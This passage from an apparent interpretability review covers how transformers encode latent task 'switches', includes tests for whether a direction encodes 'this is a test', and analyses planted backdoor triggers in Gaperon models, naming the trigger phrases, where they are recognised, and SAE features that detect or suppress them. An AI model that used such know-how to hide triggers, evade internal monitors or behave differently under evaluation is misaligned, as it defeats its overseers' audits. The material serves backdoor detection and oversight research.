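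Steering reduced the average KL divergence from the target prediction from 0.11 to 0.03 in the dice network and from 0.23 to 0.06 in the Markov network. In the regression network, the typical error relative to the target fell from 2.8 to 1.1. That is a large improvement, but steering is still far from precise, since the outputs of a typical rule have a standard deviation of about 2.5.

Several controls on the Markov network show what the effect depends on. Random vectors with the same length as the task vectors barely moved the output, from 0.231 to 0.223. The other controls all kept the correct plane and changed what Yan and colleagues inserted within it:

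| What the researchers inserted (Markov network, layer 3) | KL divergence from the target prediction |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.233 |
| Target blend of the correct task vectors | 0.062 |
| Only the most probable task in the blend | 0.092 |
| Target blend, triangle rotated by 30° | 0.075 |
| Target blend, triangle rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
| Target blend, two tasks' corners swapped | 0.143 |
| Target blend, every task given another's corner | 0.198 |

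With the corners assigned to the wrong tasks, the divergence is 0.14 to 0.20, so each corner has to belong to the right task, and not just any change within the plane would do. These figures are also a better baseline than 0.233, because even a wrong assignment improves the average slightly. It probably does so by replacing a state committed to one task with a mixture, and random targets are mostly mixtures too. The correct assignment still reduces the divergence by more than half compared with the wrong ones.

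Inserting only the most probable task did worse than inserting the full blend. Later layers therefore respond to the proportions of the tasks in the blend. In a behaviour switch, a state of this kind can move a long way towards another task before that task dominates the output, so a researcher who looks at only the most probable task would miss the movement.

Yan and colleagues also tried subtracting the task component in networks that saw three main tasks in 90 per cent of training sequences and a pool of rarer tasks in the rest. This raised the loss on the main tasks by 211 per cent of the network's total gain from context in the dice experiment, 132 per cent in the Markov experiment and 84 per cent in the regression experiment. With three new sets of random data, the dice and Markov figures averaged 177 and 130 per cent. At 100 per cent, the context would no longer help at all. The figures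 can exceed 100 because Yan and colleagues subtracted 1.5 to 2.5 times the component, which pushes the state past the centre and towards the wrong tasks. The test therefore shows that these networks depend on the task plane, but it exaggerates the effect of simply removing the component.

Two differences in method may explain why Yan and colleagues succeeded with the regression network while Yang and colleagues describe the task vectors they found for linear rules as noisy. Yang and colleagues removed the examples from the prompt in their test, whereas Yan and colleagues left them in place, edited the state at every position and changed only the part in the task plane. Yan and colleagues also trained their network on three fixed rules, which need only three reference points. The network of Yang and colleagues faced an unlimited supply of new rules in six dimensions, each of which takes six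 numbers to describe.

### What the method needs

Calculating a class mean requires knowing which task produced each sequence. Yan and colleagues tried to do without these labels in the Markov network. They grouped states that shared the same current token, found the directions along which these varied most, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the sequences into three groups. Each group contained sequences from only one chain. Vectors from these groups matched the posterior as well as vectors from labelled sequences did, and steering with them reduced the divergence to 0.063.

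Grouping by current token also deals with a possible flaw in the class mean. A die that often shows six will more often have a six as its current token, so its average state includes more of what the network stores about sixes. The two methods matched closely, which suggests that this mattered little in the Markov network. Ignoring the current token altogether made the vectors less accurate, because tokens accounted for about as much variance as tasks. In a network trained with 64 additional rare chains, vectors found that way identified the most probable task at 51 per cent of positions, compared with 99 per cent when the researchers took the token into account.

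So the clusters can be found without labels, but finding them still requires some prior knowledge. The researchers gave the algorithm only sequences from three chains and told it to look for three groups. They used labels afterwards to work out which group matched which chain. Checking posterior agreement also requires the exact probabilities behind every sequence, which Yan and colleagues didn't have when they studied personas in a large model.

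The sequences also have to be long enough to make the true die nearly certain. If a researcher estimated the vectors for dice A and B at a point where the true die had an average probability of only 0.84, each average would still include a substantial contribution from the other die's vector. The estimated vectors would be about 0.69 times their proper length, and weights calculated from them would overstate the network's confidence.

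The number of recent tokens to group by also depends on the data. Yan and colleagues trained further networks on chains with eight states in which the next state depends on the last several. When it depended on the last two, grouping by task and the last two tokens, instead of task and current token, reduced the unexplained variance from 66 to 13 per cent. When it depended on the last five, grouping by task and the last five tokens reduced it from 77 to 2 per cent. Part of that second drop could be automatic, because each task has 32,768 possible windows of five tokens, and groups with few members show little variance. For balanced bracket strings, which no fixed window can summarise, even stability fails.

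In the Markov network, layers 2 and 3 are the best place to extract a task vector. In earlier layers, the task label adds little to what the current token and the logits already explain, and in the last layers the prediction already contains much of the task information. The weights match the posterior even more closely in the last layers, but they get their meaning from an additive formula that no longer describes the state there. Yan and colleagues choose their layers by checking where the task vectors best account for new sequences from the known tasks, so this step also requires knowing the tasks.

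## What must be shown before an internal signal counts as the switch?

No exact Bayesian prediction exists for a chat model, so we must test any claim to have found its switch without one. *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) proposes three criteria for doing this. The paper applies them to transformers that must infer which statistical method suits the data in the prompt, and calls the inferred method the route.

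### Three criteria and a benchmark

- Structural necessity: when the latent task changes and the format stays fixed, the route changes in the expected direction.
- Nuisance invariance: when only the format changes, the route stays the same.
- Causal editability: some edit to the activations changes the route much more than it harms the answers.

A signal that tracks the layout of the prompt fails the second criterion, and one that a probe can read but the network doesn't use fails the third. The first two criteria are needed together, because a signal that never changes would pass the second and one that changes all the time could pass the first.

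Zhang and Ma's benchmark, RouteBench, gives the model 32 examples, each an input with 24 entries and its output, and then a new input. The data differ in three ways:

| Contrast | What differs | Which method does best |
|---|---|---|
| Dense or sparse | The linear rule uses most of the entries, or only two to four | Ridge regression, or lasso, which sets many weights to zero |
| Clean or heavy-tailed | The noise is mild, or includes extreme outliers | Ridge regression, or Huber regression, which limits the pull of outliers |
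| Global or local | One linear rule holds everywhere, or each cluster of inputs has its own | Ridge regression, or nearest neighbours, which relies on the most similar examples |

The number format and separators vary at random, so the layout gives no clue to the right method.

Zhang and Ma infer the route from the output. They run all four methods on the same prompt and pick the one whose answer is closest to the model's:

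route = the method k with the smallest |model's answer − answer of method k|

If the model answers 2.1 and the methods give 2.0 (ridge), 2.6 (lasso), 2.3 (Huber) and 3.4 (nearest neighbours), the route is ridge. Zhang and Ma call this a behavioural proxy. One weakness is that it also gives a single label to a model that blends methods. If ridge gives 2.0 and lasso gives 3.0, a blend with 60 per cent ridge gives 2.4 and counts as ridge.

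They trained five transformers, with 44 to 612 million parameters, to predict the next token, and never gave them route labels. They compared these with simpler predictors that combine the four methods:

| Predictor | Error | Route F1 | Oracle gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.239 | 48.2 | 0% |
| One fixed blend for every prompt | 0.219 | 59.7 | 22.5% |
| Blend whose weights depend on the prompt | 0.184 | 72.8 | 61.8% |
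| Router that learns to pick a method without labels | 0.176 | 77.9 | 70.8% |
| Router given hand-picked statistics of the data | 0.165 | 87.5 | 83.1% |
| Transformer, 44 million parameters | 0.234 | 56.4 | 5.6% |
| Transformer, 306 million | 0.167 | 84.1 | 80.9% |
| Transformer, 612 million | 0.162 | 85.8 | 86.5% |
| Oracle, which knows the right method | 0.150 | 100 | 100% |

Route F1 measures how well the inferred routes match the oracle's, balancing missed cases against false ones for each method. The last column shows how much of the gap between the best single method and the oracle a predictor closes. For the 306-million model, this is (0.239 − 0.167)/(0.239 − 0.150), or 80.9 per cent.

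The 612-million model predicts slightly better than the router with hand-picked statistics, yet its routes match the oracle's slightly less often. A model that blends routes well could produce this pattern. As Zhang and Ma raised the share of outliers in the data, their 167-million model's answers also shifted smoothly from ridge-like to Huber-like. So the route may be a matter of degree, like the weights Yan and colleagues measured.

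The 306-million model did well on the first two criteria. Its route changed as expected in 85.9 per cent of matched swaps of the latent task, and stayed the same in 94.8 per cent of pairs that differed only in format. When Zhang and Ma trained the 167-million model without random formats, its error barely changed, from 0.182 to 0.184, but its consistency across formats fell from 93.7 to 84.2 per cent. Testing accuracy on ordinary prompts would not have revealed this dependence on format.

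### Reading the route and editing it

In the middle layers of the 306-million-parameter model, a probe predicted the right method with an AUROC of 0.91. Zhang and Ma then trained similar probes on targets that should be hard to predict if the first result was genuine. These probes reached an AUROC of only 0.51 for shuffled route labels, 0.56 for the format template and 0.52 for prompt identity. The first probe was therefore not just detecting the format or memorising prompts.

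For the third criterion, they built pairs of prompts with the same format but different best methods. They then used activation patching, but moved only the component that lay in the route subspace. They counted a target flip when the model's answer became closest to the intended method. The controls inserted the same kind of component from other prompts:

| Source of the inserted component | Flips to the intended method | Flips to another method | Answer quality retained |
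|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt with the intended route | 73.8% | 9.7% | 96.7% |
| Random prompt | 18.7% | 21.5% | 92.8% |
| Prompt with the same route | 13.2% | 10.6% | 97.4% |
| Prompt with a wrong route | 24.5% | 39.8% | 91.9% |

The controls show that the effect depends on the route in the source prompt. Merely replacing the component produces few flips, and inserting a component from a wrong route usually leads the model to do something other than use the intended method.

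The high answer quality is harder to interpret. On dense data, ridge regression has an error of 0.149 and lasso 0.333, so a model that changed from ridge to lasso should do much worse, yet the average error rose by only 0.012. Many flips may have been small moves between methods with similar answers, but that can't be the whole explanation. In the quarter of prompts where the model's nearest method was clearest, flips were more common, at 85.9 per cent, and quality was still 95.4 per cent. A more direct test would check whether the edited output matches the answer that the inserted method gives, much as Gibson and colleagues checked their swap against a formula.

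For other behaviour switches too, requiring "little loss of quality" is useful only if "quality" means something a successful switch should leave unchanged. For example, making a model refuse a request should make its reply less helpful, but it shouldn't make its grammar worse.

Zhang and Ma conclude only that transformers trained on RouteBench can develop route-like internal variables. They do not claim to have found a discrete router or to have shown that pretrained language models use the same mechanism. They also tested mixture-of-experts networks, in which a built-in router sends each token to one of several MLPs. In the 306-million-parameter version that used one expert per token, 76.9 per cent of the router's choices matched the method each expert mostly served. So even an explicit routing decision inside a network need not be the switch a researcher is looking for.

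### How to build a minimal pair

A minimal pair is two prompts that differ only in the evidence for the latent task. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, have an especially clean way to make one. Their two-layer transformer sees four strings with labels and must label a fifth. In some sequences the label is the first letter of the string, and in others it is the last:

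| Rule | Labelled examples | New string | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy first | mbtka: m, vodpe: v, rjxis: r, hwqul: h | cznfy | c |
| Copy last | mbtka: a, vodpe: e, rjxis: s, hwqul: l | cznfy | y |

Bruijns and colleagues turn one sequence into the other by relabelling the four examples under the other rule. The strings, their order, the punctuation and the query stay the same. The labels are different letters, but because the strings are random, no letter is consistently associated with one rule across many pairs.

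As intended, relabelling made networks that had learned to infer the rule follow the other rule, so their accuracy on the original answer fell from at least 98 per cent to below 4 per cent. The researchers then patched in single components from the original run.

They did this for two groups of networks with different training histories. Training for the balanced networks used both rules equally often throughout. Training for the imbalanced networks began with 90 per cent copy-last sequences and moved gradually to an equal mixture. All 100 imbalanced networks learned to infer the rule, but only 22 of the 100 balanced ones did.

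In those 22 networks, restoring the keys of the second attention layer recovered more than 99 per cent of the lost accuracy under either rule. Yet a linear probe at the query position decoded the rule strongly only in the imbalanced networks, so a researcher relying on that probe would have missed the switch in the balanced ones. One plausible reason is that the choice lies in the last position's attention pattern, as in the selective induction heads of D'Angelo and colleagues.

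The imbalanced networks showed why removing a component and restoring it are different tests. When Bruijns and colleagues replaced the second attention layer's output with its average, copy-last accuracy stayed at 99.1 per cent. But restoring that layer's keys and values in a relabelled run fully recovered copy-last accuracy. The network could therefore use this pathway but didn't need it. An auditor who only removed the layer would conclude that it had no role, and one who only restored it would think the network depended on it.

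Bruijns and colleagues also planted a behaviour switch with no trigger phrase, by fine-tuning the networks to output a refusal token under one of the two rules. In balanced networks, moving the second layer's keys from a refused sequence into its relabelled partner made the network refuse the partner too. Fine-tuning had attached the new behaviour to the pathway that already distinguished the rules. For a time, these networks also refused many sequences under the other rule, which they were supposed to keep following.

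### Why reading and moving come apart

A detector is a feature that is active when the trigger is present, while a causal handle is a feature whose removal or addition changes the behaviour. A single direction can be both, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. SAE features can also detect a trigger without controlling the response. Between layers 9 and 12 of the 167M RouteBench model, the AUROC of a probe reading the route fell only from 0.89 to 0.84, while the share of target flips fell from 69.1 to 48.3 per cent. The network had probably used much of the route information by layer 12, though a trace of it remained readable.

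The opposite case is more surprising. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied function vectors, each calculated as the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. It tested 12 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital or the opposite of a word, in six models with seven to nine billion parameters. Nadaf added each vector to the model's activations on prompts without examples and measured how often the model answered correctly.

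Nadaf then used the logit lens to look for the right answer inside the same models when they ran without steering. The logit lens applies a model's output layer to an intermediate state and shows which tokens that state would make most likely. Reading the answer this way succeeded if the right token was among the top ten for more than 10 per cent of inputs at some layer. Steering succeeded if accuracy exceeded 10 per cent. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 passed both tests, 10 passed only the steering test, 3 passed only the reading test, and 1 failed both. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, steering produced the right capital 88 per cent of the time, while the logit lens never found it for more than 5.6 per cent of countries.

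Some of these answers were present in a form that the logit lens can't read. A small nonlinear probe found them in 5 of the 10 cases that could only be steered. To check that the probe wasn't succeeding by other means, Nadaf trained an identical one on shuffled answers. On the task of naming an object's colour, the real probe had the right answer in its top ten 82 to 88 per cent of the time, but the shuffled control did as well or better. There are few colours, so a list of the ten most common nearly always contains the right one. This control ruled out six apparent successes, one in each model.

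The title claims a little more than the experiment shows. Nadaf couldn't read the answer, such as "Paris", but a probe for the task, naming a capital, might well have succeeded, since each vector is itself a difference between activations with and without examples of that task. The result does show that a direction can start a computation whose outcome becomes readable only much later, or not at all. Steering generally worked best in early layers, while answers became readable in late ones.

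Two common shortcuts also did badly. One is listing the tokens that a direction promotes. Vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy promoted mostly unrelated word fragments, so judging them by these lists would have meant rejecting them. The other is comparing the angles between directions. After Nadaf controlled for the task a vector came from, its similarity to the vector for another phrasing of that task explained at most 1.1 percentage points more of the variation in how well it transferred. Two directions that both supposedly represent "test" could point almost the same way and still have different effects.

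Moving a signal can also mislead. As Nadaf notes, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that an intervention can work through a dormant pathway that has little to do with where the network normally stores the information. A direction that changes behaviour when a researcher adds it may therefore play no part in the model's usual switch. This is another reason to use values from a matched run, at their natural size, and to test removal as well as addition.

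### When the map does the work

Most of the edits so far changed a linear part of the activations. But a network may store some information nonlinearly. Language models, for example, seem to represent the days of the week in a circle. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a researcher allows for any form of storage.

They study causal abstraction, a standard way to test whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The test has four steps:

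1. Apply an invertible function, called an alignment map, to the activations of a layer.
2. Choose the coordinates that are supposed to hold one of the algorithm's variables, and replace them with their values from another input.
3. Reverse the map and let the network finish its computation.
4. Check whether the output is what the algorithm would give with that variable replaced.

The researcher trains the map to make the fourth step succeed as often as possible. Most earlier work allowed only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly under five assumptions:

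- It is possible to number the inputs one by one, as it is for text.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same state.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that leads to it.
- The steps of the algorithm fit in order into the network's layers, with at least one neuron to spare in each.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each input can be identified from the state it produces. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute the algorithm's answer after the replacement and select a state that makes the network give that answer, so the network only has to output what the map has already computed.

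The fifth assumption excludes untrained networks, but the experiments found the same problem in them. In one task, the model read a sentence in which one person gives something to another and had to name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had a single internal variable, the order in which the names occurred. An eight-layer nonlinear map made this algorithm fit a 410-million-parameter language model almost perfectly at every stage of training, even when the weights were still random. The model began to succeed at the task only after about 3,000 training steps. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model.

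A linear map can miss a nonlinear switch that the network really uses, but a more flexible map can make it look as if the network has a switch when it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be. They suggest using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing accuracy against complexity case by case. Linear maps can also mislead, since they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task.

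Testing a trained map on new data offers some protection against the map supplying computation that the network lacks. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names that were not in its training data, its accuracy was low. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. The task vectors of Yan and colleagues are less exposed to this problem because they are plain averages and need no trained map.

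### Testing a claim about "this is a test"

Suppose a researcher averages a chat model's activations on benchmark questions, subtracts the average on real conversations, and claims that the resulting direction encodes "this is a test". The claim should face these tests in order:

1. Show that there is a switch. Give the model the same request many times, in situations that are tests and in situations that aren't, and check that its behaviour differs by more than it does between repeated runs. If it doesn't, the direction can be a detector at most.
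2. Change the situation and keep the format. An agent might receive a log showing that a server has real customers, or a log with the same layout and length showing that a script set up the server for a trial. The signal should change.
3. Change the format and keep the situation. Rewrite a multiple-choice benchmark question as a chat message, but leave in the evidence that it is a test. The signal should stay about the same. This direction could easily fail here, because its two sets of prompts also differ in format.
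4. Check what a probe along the direction can read. It should recognise tests from sources that played no part in finding the direction. With shuffled labels, or with the prompt template as the target, a similar probe should do little better than chance.
5. Move the signal both ways between the matched prompts from the second test. Each run should then behave like its partner, whose behaviour stands in for the missing ideal prediction. Random directions of the same size and values from another prompt of the same kind should do much less, and the model's fluency and knowledge should survive. A direction that passes the earlier tests but fails this one is a detector and not a causal handle.
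6. If only a nonlinear map finds the signal, fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights, and try both maps on new situations. If the map works equally well on the random copy, its success is no evidence that the trained model has the switch.

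## Does a planted trigger in a large model work like a task variable?

Researchers can run many of these tests in a real language model using the Gaperon models, because they know both the trigger and the behaviour it sets off. The models come in three sizes, usually called 1B, 8B and 24B for their billions of parameters, and each learned two switches during pretraining. The phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" switches the model to French, and "Illustrium Solaris Perpetuum" switches it to German. *Gaperon* reports that the French phrase worked on 91.2 per cent of new documents in the 1B model, 98.9 per cent in the 8B model and 99.3 per cent in the 24B model. The corresponding figures for the German phrase were 89.6, 98.3 and 99.0 per cent.

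In the terms of the toy experiments, the latent task is the language of the continuation, and the phrase is the evidence for it. A switch has a very low prior probability, since only about one in four million of the 8B model's training tokens belonged to a trigger. But the phrases should almost never occur in ordinary text, so a single occurrence is decisive evidence, like the special symbol in the dice example.

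Three studies from Inria, a French research institute, traced what happens between the phrase and the first foreign word. They have mostly the same authors and all use this family of models, so their agreement is not independent replication.

### How nine tokens become one signal

Lasnier and colleagues first looked for the place where the model recognises the phrase. They patched activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a matched fake, one layer and token position at a time, and measured the effect on the first token of the foreign continuation:

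Δ = log p(first token, after patching) − log p(first token, with the fake trigger)

A large Δ means that the copied state carries information that distinguishes the real phrase from other Latin. Across model sizes and languages, this information appeared at the last token of the phrase, between 7.5 and 25 per cent of the way through the network. In the 24B model, it appeared there within the first four to seven layers, so the model's greater depth did not delay recognition much. The exception was the German trigger in the 1B model, where the information appeared first at an earlier token and reached the last one only around layer 12.

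In the 8B model, Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the whole French trigger, restored the correct state at its last token at one layer, and repeated this for each layer. Recovery rose in an S-shaped curve between layers 3 and 7, most steeply around layers 4 and 5. The effect was spread across many attention heads. No single head in these layers accounted for more than about 3 per cent of it, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25 per cent. When they shuffled the trigger's nine tokens at random, the effect of every head fell to nearly zero.

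The order of whole words matters less than the order of the tokens within them. Four of the five ways to reorder the three words kept the success rate at 96 per cent or more, and only complete reversal reduced it much, to 69.8 per cent. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the heads first assemble each word from its tokens, which have to be in order, and then add up the words, whose order hardly matters. This resembles the memorising circuit that Gibson and colleagues found in their Markov networks, which depended on the order of the states within each pair but then averaged over the pairs, discarding the order of the pairs themselves.

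In the 8B model, Lasnier and colleagues place recognition at 7.5 to 12.5 per cent of the depth, or roughly layers 2 to 4 of 32, which is slightly earlier than the layers 3 to 7 found by Kulumba and colleagues. The difference may come from how each study corrupted the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues normally used random noise, but repeated their main measurements with common English words in place of the trigger tokens. At layer 3, restoring the last token recovered 1 per cent of the effect with noise and 47 per cent with English words, but from layer 7 onwards the two kinds of corruption gave nearly the same recovery. The noise seems to have left the heads in the first few layers after layer 3 without usable input. The fake triggers of Lasnier and colleagues are also coherent tokens, so they too would tend to place recognition earlier.

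### A signal that language probes miss

After layer 7, the signal stays at the last trigger token. Kulumba and colleagues replaced the state at that position with its corrupted version at a single layer and left the rest of the run intact. Whichever layer they chose, this reduced the French preference by about 95 per cent when the corruption used English words and by more than 100 per cent when it used noise. With noise, the output ended up further from French than when the whole phrase was corrupted.

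The test guarantees part of this result. In the first layers, the state at the last position holds part of the trigger, and after the last layer the model computes the next token from that state alone. The middle layers are more informative, because later attention heads could have read the phrase again from the other eight tokens but did not make up for the information lost at the last position. Corrupting those eight tokens from layer 28 onwards had almost no effect.

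However, the handover may not be complete by layer 7. Copying the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22 per cent of the effect on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points across prompts. Lasnier and colleagues also found that a head in layer 17 was among the most important for both triggers in this model. Yet removing the layer's attention output did little to stop the switch, and Kulumba and colleagues say its role is unclear.

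They then tested whether the signal resembles the model's representation of natural French. At each layer they trained a probe on 30 pairs of English and French sentences. The probes classified natural French text as French throughout the network. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly in layers 17 to 26, and as French only at the very end. But the corruption test had shown that the state in those layers carried the information that would produce French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the signal travels in a subspace orthogonal to the model's natural French direction, and that monitoring the middle layers for language-like activity would miss it.

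Kulumba and colleagues explain that their claim about orthogonality is weaker than the rest. To find the natural French direction, they subtracted the state for each of 30 English sentences from the state for its French translation. If the direction were stable, the differences would point roughly the same way, but they did so only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29 the direction was poorly defined, so there was no stable axis for the signal to be orthogonal to. The causal experiments don't depend on this direction, but they show only that the signal is present, not what angle it makes with French.

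The probe result also has a simpler explanation. A natural French sentence is in French so far and will continue in French, so a probe trained on such sentences cannot learn to distinguish the current language from the upcoming one. A triggered prompt is in English (apart from the Latin) but is about to continue in French, so a probe that outputs "English" may be correctly classifying the text so far. This probe is also only one of many that could separate 60 sentences in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and another might have classified the triggered prompts differently. Kulumba and colleagues found that small nonlinear language classifiers also failed in the middle layers, but these were trained on the same ambiguous labels.

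So a probe for language doesn't detect the signal, but a classifier trained to separate real triggers from fake ones might detect it in the same state.

### How the signal becomes French

The final MLP contributes far more than any other component to turning the signal into French. When Kulumba and colleagues copied only its output into the corrupted run, they recovered about 62 per cent of the gap between French and English logits.

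By then the trigger appears to use the model's ordinary language machinery. Lasnier and colleagues compared two lists of attention heads. For the first, they compared prompts containing the real trigger with prompts containing a fake one, and ranked the heads by how much each head's average activation raised the probability of the foreign continuation. For the second, they used no trigger and changed the language of the preceding text instead. They measured the overlap between the top ten heads on each list with the Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Five shared heads give 5/15, or 0.33.

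In the 8B model, the overlap was 0.33 for French (five shared heads) and 0.43 for German (six). Across the three model sizes, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six heads. Random lists would average below 0.01. The models also relied on many of the same language heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no trigger, so planting the triggers did not create these heads. In the 8B model, the average output of the head that ranked highest on both lists under the French trigger also resembled its output after natural French text, with a cosine similarity of 0.37 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The similarity between French and German was closer to zero.

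Random lists are an easy baseline to beat, though. Both rankings score a head by how much it raises the probability of the same foreign word, so a late head that writes the output language would rank high on both, regardless of how the signal reached it. The overlap is therefore evidence that the trigger's signal ends up in the ordinary language circuit, but much weaker evidence that the model uses that circuit to recognise the phrase.

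Lasnier and colleagues removed the shared heads and compared the effect on perplexity, which is higher when a text is less predictable to the model, with the effect of removing random heads. Removing the shared heads made German continuations less predictable, both after the trigger and after natural German. For French, it made almost no difference in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues think these models have redundant ways of producing French because they were trained on so much of it. If so, the heads can carry the French signal without being needed to produce French, like the pathway in the imbalanced networks of Bruijns and colleagues.

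These findings are consistent with the probe results because the two concern different layers. For French in the 8B model, the clearest overlap involves one head in layer 27 and two in layer 30, whereas the probes indicate "English" most clearly in layers 17 to 26. The early layers compose a signal specific to the trigger phrase, the middle layers carry it in a form that language probes do not detect, and the last few layers read it out using components that also handle natural French.

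### Splitting the signal into features

Kulumba and colleagues could stop the switch by corrupting one position, but this also removed whatever else the model had stored there, and the output was sometimes nonsense. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) tried to find smaller targets with sparse autoencoders, because researchers can remove or add each feature's direction separately.

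Antoun and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of the 1B and 8B models. They took the training text from the models' pretraining mixture. About 0.02 per cent of the examples contained a trigger in the ordinary version, and about 1 per cent did in an enriched version.

To find the features that belong to a trigger, they compared three sets of text:

- 5,000 English prompts that end with the trigger.
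- 10,000 ordinary requests to translate English into the trigger's target language.
- 100,000 samples of pretraining text without triggers, about 100 million tokens in all.

The translation requests matter because a feature for "write French now" would be active in them too. Someone comparing only triggered prompts with plain English ones could mistake that feature for the trigger.

They scored each feature by F1, which combines precision (the share of its activations that occur on the trigger) with recall (the share of triggers on which it is active):

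F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One attention feature was active on 99.4 per cent of the French triggers, but only 21.3 per cent of its activations were on triggers, so its F1 was 0.35. The best residual-stream feature in another SAE had a recall of 100 per cent and a precision of 99.8 per cent, or about ten false alarms in roughly 100 million tokens.

None of the three sets in this contrast contains matched fake triggers, which the study by Lasnier and colleagues did include. A feature that is active after any odd string of three Latin words could therefore score almost as well as one specific to the real phrase, provided such strings are rare in the pretraining text.

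### Detectors and causal handles

A feature with a high F1 is a detector. To count as a causal handle, it also had to pass at least one of two intervention tests, which Antoun and colleagues ran on 100 short English prompts.

In the ablation test, they appended the trigger, replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, and set up to ten of the highest-scoring features to zero. They then measured how far the rate of switching fell. The reconstruction is imperfect and can break the switch by itself, so they counted the result only if at least half the outputs were still in the target language before they removed any features. In the steering test, they left out the trigger and added the direction of one feature:

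new x = x + α m d

Here x is the model's activation, d is the feature's direction, m is an estimate of the feature's largest activation on clean prompts, and α is a strength between 0.5 and 4.

The table gives the best results for the main type of SAE at layer 15 of the 8B model.

| Trigger | SAE training text | Best F1 | Clean prompts that switch when steered | Fall in triggered switching after ablation |
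|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | Ordinary | 0.95 | 95% | 38 points |
| French | Trigger-enriched | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German | Ordinary | 0.95 | 7% | 2 points |
| German | Trigger-enriched | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

Each figure is the best of several training runs, so the figures in a row can come from different SAEs. But for French, a single enriched SAE accounts for nearly all of the row. Its best detector had an F1 of 0.999, and one of its features made 89 per cent of clean prompts continue in French. Removing its selected features reduced French continuations on triggered prompts from 82 to 3 per cent. After the removal, 89 per cent of the continuations were in English, so it restored the normal behaviour rather than just breaking the output.

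Enriched training helped far more with suppression than with steering. The ordinary SAEs already had a feature that could make the model switch to French, but removing their selected features stopped fewer than half of the triggered switches. There may be several ways to push the model into French, and an SAE trained on few triggers can learn one of them but miss the one the trigger uses.

The part of the network the features came from mattered even more. At the same layer, attention and MLP features in the enriched SAEs also reached an F1 of 1.00 on the French trigger, but steering with them produced French at most 2 per cent of the time, and removing them reduced triggered French by at most 2 points. This is probably because the residual stream is a running sum. By layer 15, the early heads have already added the trigger signal to it. The layer's attention and MLP outputs may change when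 the signal is present, but deleting what they add doesn't remove the signal added earlier.

The final layer also has a feature that is informative but useless for controlling the output language. The best French feature there was active on 95 per cent of triggers, but its precision was only 19 per cent, and it mostly promoted common French function words. A gradient-based estimate of which features influenced the output ranked it among the top 20 on 92 per cent of prompts. But steering with it or the other two candidates never produced French more than 3 per cent of the time. With all three removed, the trigger produced French slightly more often, 77 per cent of the time instead of 71. Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a choice the model has already made.

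An intervention can also fail because of the SAE. With a second type of SAE, the best French detector on enriched data again had an F1 of 1.00, but steering and ablation hardly worked. Some residual-stream SAEs of the main type also detected the trigger perfectly, but their reconstructions removed the French response even when nothing was deleted. On the 24B model, training did not converge reliably enough for any test.

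### Why was German so hard to start?

Removing the right features in the enriched SAE reduced triggered German from 92 per cent to zero, but no feature from the enriched SAEs could reliably start German on a clean prompt. German makes up less than 1 per cent of the model's training text, which Antoun and colleagues suggest is too little for one direction to bring the language out. For similar reasons, Kulumba and colleagues left the German trigger out of their circuit analysis after early experiments gave noisy results.

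Another result from Antoun and colleagues makes this explanation doubtful. They also trained SAEs on text with every trigger removed. At layer 15, one residual-stream feature from these SAEs made 93 per cent of clean prompts continue in German, and another made 91 per cent continue in French. So a single direction can push the 8B model into German, and the enriched SAEs seem to have lacked a suitable one. Perhaps their capacity went to features that recognise the phrase rather than features for the language that follows it.

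The trigger-free SAEs were meant to approximate an audit in which nobody knows the trigger. At layer 15 they detected the phrases fairly well, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. But the researchers could not test whether the trigger works through the features that steered so well, because the reconstruction alone cut triggered French to 16 per cent and triggered German to zero. At layer 26 the ablation test was valid, and removing features reduced French from 75 to 39 per cent and German from 92 to 39 per cent. Antoun and colleagues conclude that such SAEs can learn ways to change the language, but that identifying how the trigger causes the behaviour still requires examples of the trigger. Although the SAEs were trained without the trigger, the researchers used the known phrases to choose which features to test, and detection without knowing the trigger is a harder problem.

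### Do different triggers share a signal?

In the toy models of Yan and colleagues, each task has its own vector, but the Gaperon triggers look less separate. In the enriched SAE that worked well for French, the same feature was also the best detector of the German phrase. That feature therefore responds to something the two phrases share, perhaps that a switch is due, and some other part of the state must specify the language.

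This result held across more than one SAE. Antoun and colleagues trained an SAE on the residual stream at nearly every layer and looked for features with an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers. The 8B model had such features in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible, while the 1B model had none in 10. The overlap between the attention heads for the French and German triggers also rose with model size, from 0.18 in the 1B model to 0.33 in the 8B model and 0.43 in the 24B model.

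There is also some causal evidence for sharing. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models from the Gaperon, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, each with up to eight backdoors. Besides the switches to French and German, some phrases made the text positive or negative, put it in upper or lower case, or replaced it with a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". They then trained each model to ignore one phrase and tested the others.

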